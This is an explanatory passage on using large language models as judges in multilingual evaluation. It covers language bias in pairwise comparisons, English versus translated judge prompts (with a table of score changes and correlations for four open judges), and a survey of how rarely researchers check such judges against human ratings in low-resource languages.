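Comparing two texts in the same language removes a judge's leniency towards that language, but it can't help a judge that doesn't understand the texts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-5.1, choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions in 15 languages. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where two of the models did little better than guessing. Accuracy was lower in Chinese and Japanese than in Italian, which has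 less text online, so the amount of text isn't the only factor. The gaps between languages were smaller for mathematics and engineering than for subjects such as psychology and business.

If the two texts are in different languages, the leniency doesn't cancel out. When the question was in English, most models leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred the English answer and others preferred the one in the question's language. This seems to conflict with the single scores in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, where English was among the lowest-scoring languages. The studies used different models and texts, but a developer shouldn't assume that answers in a language with generous single scores will also win direct comparisons.

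### English or translated instructions

Hada and colleagues wrote their judge prompts in English, as did Fu and Liu, because earlier research had found that models often do worse with instructions in other languages. Mehrabi and colleagues tested this choice on four open judges in 27 languages. Most of the texts the judges scored were human-written references, such as professional translations, so they deserved high scores.

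The table shows how much a judge's average score changed when the researchers translated the instructions, rubric and score descriptions into the language of the text. It also shows the correlation with human ratings for a set of machine translations involving African languages.

| Judge | Change in average score | Correlation, English instructions | Correlation, translated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
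| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.10 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Translated instructions improved Gemma's ordering of the translations, made little difference to the Qwen models and harmed Aya. Aya's average score fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemma's improvement is less impressive because its scores with the plain English prompt were unusually low. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so bad translations may have caused some of the harm.

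In the same study, all four judges' scores correlated better with human ratings when the prompt assigned a role, such as an expert evaluator of translations into the language in question, than when it gave the ordinary English instructions. Aya's correlation rose the most, from 0.33 to 0.40. Having the judge translate the text into English first and assess the result worked worst overall. Grammatical mistakes can disappear in translation, so the judge may miss them.

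The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the type of prompt explained only 1.2%. Differences in how judges responded to each prompt explained another 5.6%, so a developer who switches judges can't assume that the old prompt is still the best one.

### How often researchers check multilingual judges

In most languages, developers know little about how well their judge works. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators*, a 2025 study that Mehrabi and colleagues cite, found that judges agree less with people in languages with fewer resources. Human checks are therefore most useful in these languages, where raters are also hardest to find.

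*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed papers in the main archive of language-technology research. A keyword search found 650 that mention LLM judges in their titles or abstracts. Only 33 used one to evaluate text in a multilingual or low-resource setting. The search would have missed papers that name a language without using a term such as "multilingual".

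Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight didn't evaluate it. Three of those eight used the judge in low-resource languages. One relied on GPT-4o alone to assess Nepali text, citing earlier research on its multilingual abilities. Another used three models to score answers in Yoruba. The third treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages as the correct answers.

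The figure of 23 also makes the checking look more thorough than it was, because a paper counts as checked even if it checked only one of its languages. One team built a judge of conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. By contrast, the WMT 2025 multilingual shared task, a competition covering 30 languages, combined automatic evaluation with human ratings of part of the data.

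Ten of the 33 papers also depended on a single developer, using only GPT models as judges. Nineteen papers included at least one low-resource language, but such languages made up at least half of the languages in only eight papers, six of which focused on South Asia. No paper covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

The survey recommends collecting human ratings for at least a small sample of texts in each low-resource language. Even 100 rated texts would give an estimate of how often a judge agrees with people, accurate to within about 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to choose between two similar prompts, but it would reveal a judge that works in Turkish and fails in Bengali.
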